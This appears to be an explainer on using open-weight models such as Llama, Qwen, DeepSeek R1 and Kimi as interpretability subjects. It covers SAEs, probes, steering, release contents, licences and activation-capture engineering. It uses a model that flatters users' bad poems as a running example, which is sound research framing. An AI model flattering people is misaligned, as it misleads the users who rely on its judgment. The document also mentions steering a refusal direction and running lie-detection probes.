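# Llama, Qwen and other open-weight models as subjects of interpretability research

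## What an open-weight model is and how researchers look inside one

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. The main families come from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). The developers of Claude and GPT sell access to their models without releasing the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, which Pythia and OLMo provide but Llama and Qwen don't. Everyday usage is looser, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that "open source", applied to AI, mostly means open weights.

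A customer of a closed model sends text in and gets text back. Someone who has the weights can also record the activations, the numbers the model computes internally, and change them mid-run to see how the output changes. Interpretability, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do, relies heavily on both recording and changing activations. Researchers usually get only the finished weights, without the training data or the checkpoints saved during training, so there are some questions they can't answer.

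### How a transformer processes a token

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes interpretability tools for the Qwen family, reports that Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, has 36 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers.

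Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from each token's stream: a query, a key and a value. For the token at position $t$ it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and turns the results into shares that sum to one:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

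Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up the value vectors, weighted by those shares, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at position $t$. For example, in "Marie moved to Paris because she", a head can bring information about Marie to the position of "she". Each layer runs many heads in parallel.

The second part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a sub-network that works on each token separately:

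$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, the function $\sigma$ transforms each number nonlinearly (in the original design, by setting negative numbers to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. Llama 3 and other recent models use a more elaborate version of this block.

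Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream after any layer equals the token's original vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far, so a researcher can examine each block's contribution separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

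A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single MLP in a layer with many sub-networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, only the few with the highest scores run, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the stream. Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion for each token, as AIwire's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025) reported. For a newer model in the series, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters, with roughly 104 billion active. In both models, about 96% of the weights are unused for any given token.

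The experts still share one residual stream, so tools that work on the stream should carry over to an MoE model without much redesign. Tracing what individual weights do is harder, because different tokens pass through different experts. The stream can also be surprisingly narrow. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with 30 billion weights, has a stream of 2,048 numbers, half the width of the one in Qwen3-8B, a "dense" model, in which every token passes through all the weights.

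### Base, instruct, reasoning and distilled models

Two models with the same architecture and size can behave very differently depending on how they were trained after the first stage. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation turns it into an instruct model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in both forms, so researchers can compare them.

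A reasoning model has been further trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes such models as generating long runs of intermediate tokens and giving more accurate final answers. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, is a well-known open example. This further training can be extensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more of it, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) across hundreds of kinds of task.

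Distilled models are the easiest to misread. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained on text written by R1. It learned to reason at length as R1 does, but it contains none of R1's weights. Findings about its internals therefore describe a modified Llama and may not hold for R1, an MoE model more than 80 times its size. Researchers still study it, and Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing model internals, has a page of tools for it from February 2025, *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* (2025). Most independent researchers cannot study R1 itself, as the interpretability company Goodfire acknowledged when it published its own work on the full model, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

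### Superposition

The neuron is the obvious unit to study, but a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes its meaning unclear. Its meaning would be clear if, for example, it responded only to the word "blue" and changing it changed what the model wrote about blue things.

The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector, and it uses many more of these directions than the vector has numbers. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) splits the idea into four assumptions: an activation is a combination of independent, interpretable features; each feature is a direction, and the length along it gives the feature's strength; only a few features are active at once; and there are more features than dimensions.

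Some arithmetic shows why the third assumption matters so much. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions of length one in this space typically have an overlap (dot product) of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Suppose a model stores 65,536 features along random directions, and someone measures the strength of one of them. If 50 others are active at full strength, their overlaps add up to a disturbance of about √50/64, or 0.11, which is tolerable against a signal of 1. If all the others were active, the disturbance would be about 4, and the signal would be lost.

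All this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons respond to several concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so such neurons do not prove superposition. There is also good evidence that some concepts do not correspond to single straight directions. The survey describes linear directions as a useful approximation in some settings, which seems about right, and most of the tools in this field depend on that approximation.

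### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small network that researchers train for this purpose, separately from the model under study. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}))$$

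ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from what is left, and training adjusts both halves to make the squared error small:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

In this invented example, each activation has three numbers, the dictionary has five features and $k = 2$. To keep the arithmetic short, the biases are zero and the encoder uses the same five directions as the decoder. The activation is $x = (-1.0, -1.7, 1.0)$.

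| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | After ReLU | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies the two surviving directions by their strengths and adds them, which gives $\hat{x} = (-1.176, -1.568, 1.0)$. The squared error is 0.176² + 0.132², about 0.048, which is roughly 1% of the squared length of $x$. If feature 3 stood for French and feature 4 for legal language, we could interpret $x$ as "French, and strongly legal". Feature 5 scored 0.22 mainly because its direction overlaps with that of feature 4. Some crosstalk like this is unavoidable because five directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, but TopK removed it in this example.

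The limit on active features matters because, without it, three directions could rebuild any three-number activation perfectly, and many different sets of three would do equally well, most of them meaningless. Older dictionaries had no fixed limit. Their training instead penalized features in proportion to their strengths, which kept most at zero but also made the strengths of the rest too low.

Real dictionaries are bigger. The one for Qwen3-8B in *Qwen-Scope* has about 65,000 features for an activation of 4,096 numbers, and comes in versions that keep 50 or 100 features active per token. The average number of active features is called the dictionary's L0. Researchers, or another language model, collect the passages on which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common, because nobody supplies the concepts in advance. The loss measures only how accurately the dictionary rebuilds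 the activation, so a low loss does not guarantee that the features mean anything or that the model uses them.

### Probes and steering

Someone who already knows what to look for can use a simpler tool. A linear probe is a classifier that reads one property from an activation $h$:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so $p$ can serve as a probability. To train a probe for legal language, a researcher runs the model on passages with and without it, records the activations, and fits $w$ and $b$ to the labels. With $w = (0, -1, 1)$ and $b = -1$, the activation from the toy case gives sigmoid(1.7), or about 0.85. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate. A good score shows that the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it.

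Steering is the natural follow-up, since it tests for an effect. The researcher adds a direction $d$ to the activation while the model runs, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,d$$

The direction can come from a dictionary, from a probe, or from the difference between average activations on two sets of texts. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction matters to the model's behaviour. According to Goodfire, as the strength of a feature for dogs goes up, the answers typically have more and more to do with dogs, and past some point they stop making sense.

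Overlap between directions causes side effects here too. Setting $\alpha = -1$ for feature 3 of the toy dictionary removes French exactly, leaving $(-1.0, -1.7, 0)$, but the score of feature 5 jumps from 0.22 to 1.02, so TopK now keeps it. Directions in a real model overlap much less, but the side effect is of the same kind. A successful intervention also doesn't show that the direction is the only one that represents the concept. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that switches a model's refusals on and off may be one of several internal representations of refusal.

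### Why the subjects grew

Researchers developed much of this on very small models. The 2023 Anthropic study that did much to popularise sparse autoencoders used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and a common worry afterwards was that the method would fail on anything larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) largely answered this worry by extracting features for things like sarcasm and errors in code from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its weights are closed, however, so outsiders could not repeat the work on it. Researchers had two reasons to want large open models. First, small models lack some of the behaviour people most want to explain. A one-layer network does not work through a problem, notice a mistake and backtrack, while Goodfire found features for this kind of backtracking in R1. Second, large models are more like the systems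 in use. Goodfire argues in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* that these systems are very big, have mixture-of-experts layers, reason over many steps and call external tools. In 2024, He and colleagues still considered the field "somewhat disconnected from industrial-scale language models".

Researchers quickly built dictionaries for increasingly large open-weight models. Llama Scope provided dictionaries for every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in October 2024, and Goodfire released one for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in January 2025. Dictionaries for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 followed later in 2025, and one for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking in February 2026.

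At the end of 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro is arguably the leading open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match scores that proprietary models reached earlier. On 3 December, it put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro's developer, Moonshot AI, reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. K3.1 Pro does less well on Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the older Kimi K3 is 22nd with 1,488 points, K3.1 Pro is 29th with 1,482, and GLM-5.3 is 30th. The six-point gap between the two Kimi models means little, since IT之家 treats a seven-point gap at the top of the same table as close to a tie.

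## Checking what a release contains and which questions it can support

A model's value as a research subject depends less on its leaderboard score than on what the developer released along with the final weights, because that determines which questions a researcher can answer.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model praises users' bad poems. The table lists what a release might include and a question each item would help answer.

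| Item | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Which activations change when the model flatters someone, and does removing a direction stop it? |
| Base and instruct versions | Did the base model already flatter, or did later training add the habit? |
| Distilled versions | Does the habit pass to a model that learns from this one's outputs? |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Does the flattery depend on the format of the conversation? |
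| Technical report | Which stages of training could have rewarded praise? |
| Licence | May the researcher publish a modified copy that doesn't flatter? |
| Training code | How exactly did the developer filter the data and calculate rewards? |
| Training data | Which documents contain similar praise? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When in training did the habit appear? |
| Optimizer state | What happens if training resumes from that point without those documents? |

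The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the chat template is the format that uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's. The optimizer state is a set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. Someone who has this state can resume training roughly as if there had been no interruption. Without it, the algorithm has to build up the averages again, and the continued run diverges from what the original would have done.

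The final weights alone are enough for many experiments. A researcher can record and change activations, fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on blunt criticism, and have someone else repeat the whole experiment on the same weights. But the weights don't include a record of how they were trained. A flattery direction might come from gushing book reviews in the first stage of training or from paid raters who preferred compliments in a later one, and it could look much the same in both cases. Researchers can use other evidence, such as results from a similar model with public training data, but it is usually weaker.

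### Open weights and open source

The label "open source" implies that a model comes with most of the items in the table. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more than downloadable weights. Its definition for AI, which Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) dates to 28 October 2024, requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

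In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks developers to share the training data they legally can and describe the rest in detail. OSI argues that a stricter rule would exclude fields like medicine, where the law often forbids sharing data, and would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The definition is meant for people who want to modify a model, and the rule seems reasonable for them, but it helps less with interpretability. A good description of a private dataset won't show whether it contained a particular document, and OSI mentions intermediate checkpoints and optimizer state only as examples of what a release might include. A researcher might therefore be unable to tell where a behaviour came from or when it appeared, even if the model meets the definition.

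Few well-known models meet even that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counts sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the data recipe that OSI's AI definition requires. The presentation is a bit confusing because Mozilla prints OSI's ten criteria for ordinary software beside the count, and those don't mention training data. The sixteen can't be the whole field, since Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium in the introduction for releasing its model's weights, data and training code.

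A release can have a permissive licence and still be incomplete. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have OSI-approved licences, but adds that this doesn't mean they meet OSI's AI definition.

### What the main releases include

The models that interpretability researchers use differ a good deal in what comes with the final weights. In this table, "inference code" means code for running a finished model.

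| Release | Also released | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Base and instruct versions, inference code | Data, training code, intermediate checkpoints |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Inference code | Base version of its own, data, training code, intermediate checkpoints |
| Qwen3 | Base versions for some sizes | Base version of the 32B model, data, intermediate checkpoints |
| Qwen3.5 | Base versions for some sizes, including 9B and 35B | Data, intermediate checkpoints, how "base" the base versions are |
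| DeepSeek R1 | Base version (DeepSeek-V3-Base), six distilled models, a paper on methods | Data, training code, intermediate checkpoints |
| gpt-oss | Inference code, tokenizer, tool environments | Base version, data, training code, intermediate checkpoints |
| Kimi K2 | Base and instruct versions | Data, intermediate checkpoints |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Most of the data, a detailed technical report | The rest of the data |
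| Olmo 3 | Base versions, data, code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs | Any model above 32B |

Developers of weight-only models tend to disclose the size of the training data and little else. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), gives a figure of about 15 trillion tokens of "publicly available online data". DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English for the base model behind R1. The European Open Source AI Index rates releases on fourteen criteria, and its *DeepSeek R1* entry found no further documentation of that data and no training code.

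Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), by contrast, has a release that includes every stage of the model's development (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A researcher can search nearly six trillion tokens of pretraining text for flattery, then run the saved checkpoints to find out when the model learned it. The largest version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, also does fairly well for its size. It scores 96.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 95.4 for Qwen3 32B, but 57.5 against Qwen's 67.3 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A researcher studying a trillion-parameter MoE model will probably have to accept a weight-only release.

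Ai2 also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that connects passages from the model's answers to documents in the training data. A match shows that the model could have learned something from that document, but it might well have learned it from others even without that document. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) therefore overstates what the tool does when it says that people can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". To find out whether the matching documents mattered, researchers would have to train the model again without them. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at a cost Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million, so in practice researchers would restart from a late checkpoint or use the 7-billion-parameter version.

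NVIDIA's Nemotron models are less open than Olmo 3 but more open than the weight-only releases. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, report that NVIDIA published "the vast majority of the data" for Nemotron 3.5 Super. Finding a document in that data is good evidence that the model trained on it, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the document may be in the part NVIDIA withheld. Brand and Lambert also note that NVIDIA has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train Nemotron. Some of Nemotron's behaviors may therefore come from data that DeepSeek never released.

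### When the base version is missing

To find out what instruction or reasoning training did to a model, a researcher needs the model as it was before that training. This version isn't available for several popular models.

Meta released Llama 3.3 only as an instruct model, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* (2026) entry confirms that no download page exists for a base version. Llama 3.1 70B is a fairly good stand-in, since the metadata on Meta's card, reproduced on PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* page, lists it as the base model. But comparing the two shows only the combined effect of everything Meta did to turn one into the other, which Meta describes only in outline. Qwen3 32B has no released base model either, as Ettinger and colleagues note, so researchers usually study a smaller Qwen3 model that has one.

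This is harder with gpt-oss, whose base model is listed as "undefined" in the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry. Giving the released model plain text, as one would a base model, is a poor substitute, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* card warns that the model won't work correctly outside harmony, the company's chat format. OpenAI trained it partly by large-scale distillation, according to SemiAnalysis' *gptoss 120b*, so some of what a researcher finds in it may come from another model.

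The label "base" needs checking too. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base as "pre-trained only" but says it also trained the special markers used in conversations, to make later fine-tuning more efficient. A user asked Qwen whether the 9-billion-parameter base model had received any instruction training, because its model card had "pre-trained only" in one place and "Pre-training & Post-training" in another. Only the developer can answer that reliably. If a "base" model has already seen thousands of chat transcripts, comparing it with the instruct version will underestimate the effect of such transcripts.

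The base version of Olmo 3 has the same complication. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in its middle stage of training to prepare the model for later training. With Olmo 3, though, researchers can read that data and go back to a checkpoint from before the middle stage.

DeepSeek's distilled models did not all start from ordinary base models. According to DeepSeek's model card, the two smallest Qwen ones started from Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised in mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model started from the Llama 3.1 base, but the 70-billion-parameter one started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Comparing the larger Llama model with a Llama base model therefore measures the combined effect of Meta's instruction training and DeepSeek's distillation, with no way to separate the two. Comparing it with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which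 is available, isolates the effect of distillation.

### What the licences allow

Licences matter to interpretability researchers mainly when they want to publish something, such as a fine-tuned model or a large set of outputs. DeepSeek R1 uses the MIT licence, and Qwen and gpt-oss use Apache 2.0. According to Lambert, both let people modify and redistribute a model as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek also explicitly allows training other models on R1's outputs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a separate usage policy.

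Meta's terms are stricter, and a researcher has to share contact details and accept Meta's own licence to download Llama 3.3. Anyone who distributes a model made from Llama or trained on its outputs must start the model's name with "Llama". This clause covers "any outputs or results", so it arguably applies to a dictionary trained on Llama's activations. If a user breaks the agreement, Meta can end it, and the user must then delete the files.

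DeepSeek labels DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B as MIT-licensed, but it also acknowledges, in licence notes reproduced on DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B* page, that the model derives from Llama 3.3, which was originally released under Meta's licence. The model's name also lacks the initial "Llama" that Meta's terms require. Lambert remarks that branding conditions like Meta's have mostly never stuck, and that courts haven't tested much of these licences. The risk to a university group seems low, but a group that publishes a modified version would be safer following Meta's terms as well as DeepSeek's.

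Some newer conditions apply mainly to large companies and will affect few academic groups. Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 and have revenue above $20 million. Zhipu requires a security review for use of GLM-5.3 by companies with revenue above $10 billion.

### Why a fixed download is better for replication

Despite these gaps, downloaded weights have a big advantage over a hosted model because they stay the same. Meta calls Llama 3.3 a "static model", and a copy saved in December 2024 contains the same numbers today. A company that hosts a model can change its weights, its hidden instructions or the software around it, or withdraw it. Customers may not suspect a change until they fail to reproduce an old result, and then they can't tell whether the result was wrong or the model has changed.

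A hosted version of an open-weight model may differ from the released one. Concentrate AI's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B* page lists three companies that serve this model. One stores the weights as 8-bit numbers and another as 16-bit numbers, while the page gives no precision for Alibaba, the developer. Rounding to 8 bits shifts the activations a little, perhaps enough to affect a borderline result. According to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5*, Alibaba's hosted counterpart to the largest Qwen3.5 model also has built-in tools and different default settings.

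The name of a download isn't enough to identify it exactly. DeepSeek has released more than one set of weights as R1, the original and a later one called R1-0528. The file history of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights, includes corrections to the chat template after release. Changing the template changes the tokens, and therefore the activations, for the same question. A careful paper therefore gives the exact version of the files, the precision and the template. Even then, GPUs can round slightly differently, which can change a token, and in a long chain of thought one changed token can alter everything after it. Other researchers can expect nearly identical activations on a fixed text, but they may not get the same generated text unless they also match the hardware and software.

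## Running a very large model with its activations exposed

After choosing a release, a researcher needs enough GPU memory to run it. The weights take up two bytes per parameter at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. The table gives the size of the weights and, in brackets, the number of 80 GB GPUs needed just to hold them.

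| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB (1) | 8 GB (1) | 4 GB (1) |
| 70 billion | 140 GB (2) | 70 GB (1) | 35 GB (1) |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB (17) | 671 GB (9) | 336 GB (5) |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB (25) | 1,000 GB (13) | 500 GB (7) |

Real deployments need more memory than the weights alone, because the software also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. NVIDIA's *Which inference tools support deploying DeepSeek-R1 in a self-hosted environment* gives two options for the full R1, either eight H200s with 141 GB each or sixteen H100s. These provide 1,128 GB and 1,280 GB respectively, well above the 671 GB that R1 needs at 8 bits but below the 1,342 GB it would need at 16.

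Interpretability tools use memory too. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) ran five dictionaries alongside Llama 3.1 70B on four 80 GB GPUs, and the dictionaries took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. Freeing that memory let the system handle about 50 conversations at once instead of 35.

A mixture of experts saves computation but no memory. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its router picks 8 of 256 experts in a layer, according to Vultr's *DeepSeek R1 0528*. Which experts a token needs is unknown until the router has run. If the router picked at random, a prompt of 100 tokens would leave only about 4% of a layer's experts unused, and a prompt of 500 tokens would almost certainly use them all. Researchers can keep the experts in ordinary memory and copy them to the GPU on demand, but this is very slow because a single token can need up to 37 GB of weights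 at 8 bits.

### Why fast servers make capture difficult

Recording a small model's activations takes a few lines of code. PyTorch, the library most research code uses, lets a researcher attach a function, called a hook, to any layer. The hook runs whenever the layer finishes and can copy or change its output. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a hook sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10. The altered model continues "The truth is the" with something like "lie" instead of "truth".

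Hooks also work on large models, but the software researchers normally use them with is slow. Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, which companies use to serve models to customers, are much faster. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in that adds activation capture to vLLM, recorded activations from one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model 8 times as fast as plain hooks and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research library. Its developers tuned it on the cluster where they ran the comparison, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

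The trouble is that most of the tricks that make these servers fast interfere with hooks. The server doesn't process one conversation at a time. It puts tokens from many conversations into a single long table of vectors, and it cuts long prompts into chunks that go through the model in separate passes. In one pass, the table might look like this:

| Rows | Conversation | Positions in that conversation |
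|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | A, part of a long prompt | 512–515 |
| 4 | B, writing its answer | 37 |
| 5–7 | C, a new prompt | 0–2 |

If B finishes here, C's next token could be in row 4. A hook receives only the rows, so the capture code has to work out at every pass which conversation and position each row belongs to. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a library for running probes on live models, does this from the server's schedule. It goes through the conversations in order and finds each row's position by adding its place within its chunk to the number of tokens already processed.

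When the model is split across GPUs, each GPU holds a slice of the weight matrices and computes part of a layer's output, and then the GPUs add their parts together. A hook has to run after this addition to record the complete vector, but by then every GPU has the same copy, so hooks on eight GPUs would save the same data eight times. *vLLM-Lens* therefore records on only one GPU in each group, though it still has to apply steering on all of them.

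Servers also record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it later without rerunning the Python code. Ordinary hooks are Python code, so they don't run during a replay. Researchers can turn off these recordings, called CUDA graphs, but generation then slows down a lot. Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the average delay between tokens with that of an unmodified vLLM server. The delay was 154% longer with NNsight, a research library from Northeastern University, and 443% longer with TransformerLens. *OrigaMI* puts the steering inside the recorded operations, which lengthened the delay by only 1.2%. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), an IBM plug-in, also keeps the recordings by default.

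Attention shares need separate treatment because the usual fast method, FlashAttention, computes them in small blocks and never writes them to the GPU's main memory. Storing them all would take space proportional to the square of the text's length, so Blum and colleagues keep only the shares above a threshold. A token's shares add up to one, so no more than 100 of them can reach 0.01, however long the text is. Their method reduced the server's throughput on long texts by about 5%, compared with 20% for computing the shares a second time.

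### How Goodfire recorded Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire wanted to train a dictionary on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model, and judged that it needed activations from about 3 billion tokens. It recorded activations from a single layer.

Two early decisions simplified the work. A server reads a prompt quickly because it can process many tokens at once, but it writes an answer one token at a time. Goodfire produced the text beforehand and fed it back in as prompts, so the server only had to read. CUDA graphs mainly speed up writing, so Goodfire could do without them. It then modified SGLang to work as follows:

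1. The eight GPUs in a machine process a batch of text. At the chosen layer they combine their parts of the MLP output and add the result to the residual stream, so the vectors are complete when the software captures them.
2. The server copies the vectors to a reserved area of GPU memory. This is quick because the data stays on the GPU, and the model carries on with the next layer.
3. The server adds a short record to a queue. The record contains the location of the copy, the information needed to identify its tokens, and a signal that fires when the copy is complete.
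4. A separate thread waits for the signal and moves the vectors to the computer's main memory.
5. Another thread divides the batch into its original texts, works out each token's position, compresses the vectors and writes them to disk.

The queue is there because the GPUs, the link to main memory and the disk all run at different speeds. If the model had to wait for each transfer, the server would lose most of its speed.

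Goodfire's main figures are consistent with one another:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one eight-GPU machine | 3 billion tokens ÷ 14,000 per second | 59.5 hours |
| Time on ten machines | 59.5 hours ÷ 10 | about 6 hours |
| Time at 100 tokens per second | 3 billion ÷ 100 | 347 days |
| Storage per token | 33 TB ÷ 3 billion | 11,000 bytes |

Goodfire describes the third of these times as "over a year", which slightly overstates it. It also estimates that a simpler approach on the same ten machines would have taken nearly a week, which works out at about 500 tokens per second per machine.

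The storage figure also looks right. Kimi K2's architecture closely follows DeepSeek's, and R1's residual stream has 7,168 numbers. At two bytes each, that is 14,336 bytes per token, so compression would have saved a bit under a quarter. It makes sense to choose the layer carefully, because recording 60 layers instead of one would have filled about 2,000 TB.

The run used 80 GPUs for six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $1,400, which many university groups could afford. The engineering was probably harder to come by. Goodfire reused that engineering for steering, and could turn features up or down while Kimi was writing its chain of thought.

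Smaller jobs no longer need a custom server. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with Kimi K2.5, a later trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on sixteen H100s. DeepSeek V3.2 took under three and a half minutes, also on sixteen H100s. The plug-in works only on the residual stream, so studying individual attention heads requires extending it or using another tool.

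### Options for researchers without the hardware

Sixteen H100s are still more than most groups have. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers in 2024 and found that about 61% of those since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Better open models were available by then, which suggests that cost and engineering were part of the reason researchers used weaker ones.

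NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) let researchers share a large model. With NNsight, a researcher writes PyTorch-style code to read or change a particular layer. Setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF, a publicly funded service that keeps large models loaded for many users. NDIF runs the experiment inside the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. The same code works on a small model on the researcher's own computer, so the researcher can catch most mistakes there first. One common mistake is to request layers out of order. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page, code that requests layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because the model has already passed layer 2.

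NDIF is open and free. Its *Get Started* page offers several sizes of Llama 3.1 and "DeepSeek-R1 models", which could mean the full R1 or only the distilled versions. The largest model NDIF names on its own site is Llama 3.1 405B, in *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. *Cracking open AI's black box*, a copy of NDIF's front page on another website, also lists the full R1. That page marks Llama 3.1 405B and the full R1 as "warm", and the 8B and 70B Llama models as "hot".

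"Warm" presumably means that NDIF loads the model on request. The same copy lists one NDIF machine with eight H200s and six smaller ones with four A40s each. Llama 405B needs 810 GB at 16 bits and R1 needs 671 GB at 8 bits, so the H200 machine can hold either one but not both. Researchers planning an experiment on R1 may therefore have to wait, and can check NDIF's status page first. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the computing resources are for research and education users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The page also offers Workbench, a web app for people who don't want to write code.

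Neuronpedia is easier to start with but less flexible. Its website and API let people run a prompt through a hosted model, see which dictionary features respond, and steer the model with them. The models include Llama 3.3 70B, several Qwen3.5 models and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In November 2025, Neuronpedia limited each request to the 70-billion-parameter model to four prompts of 256 tokens, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. At that rate, 3 billion tokens would take about 2.9 million requests. The service suits specific questions about a feature and was not meant for training a new dictionary.

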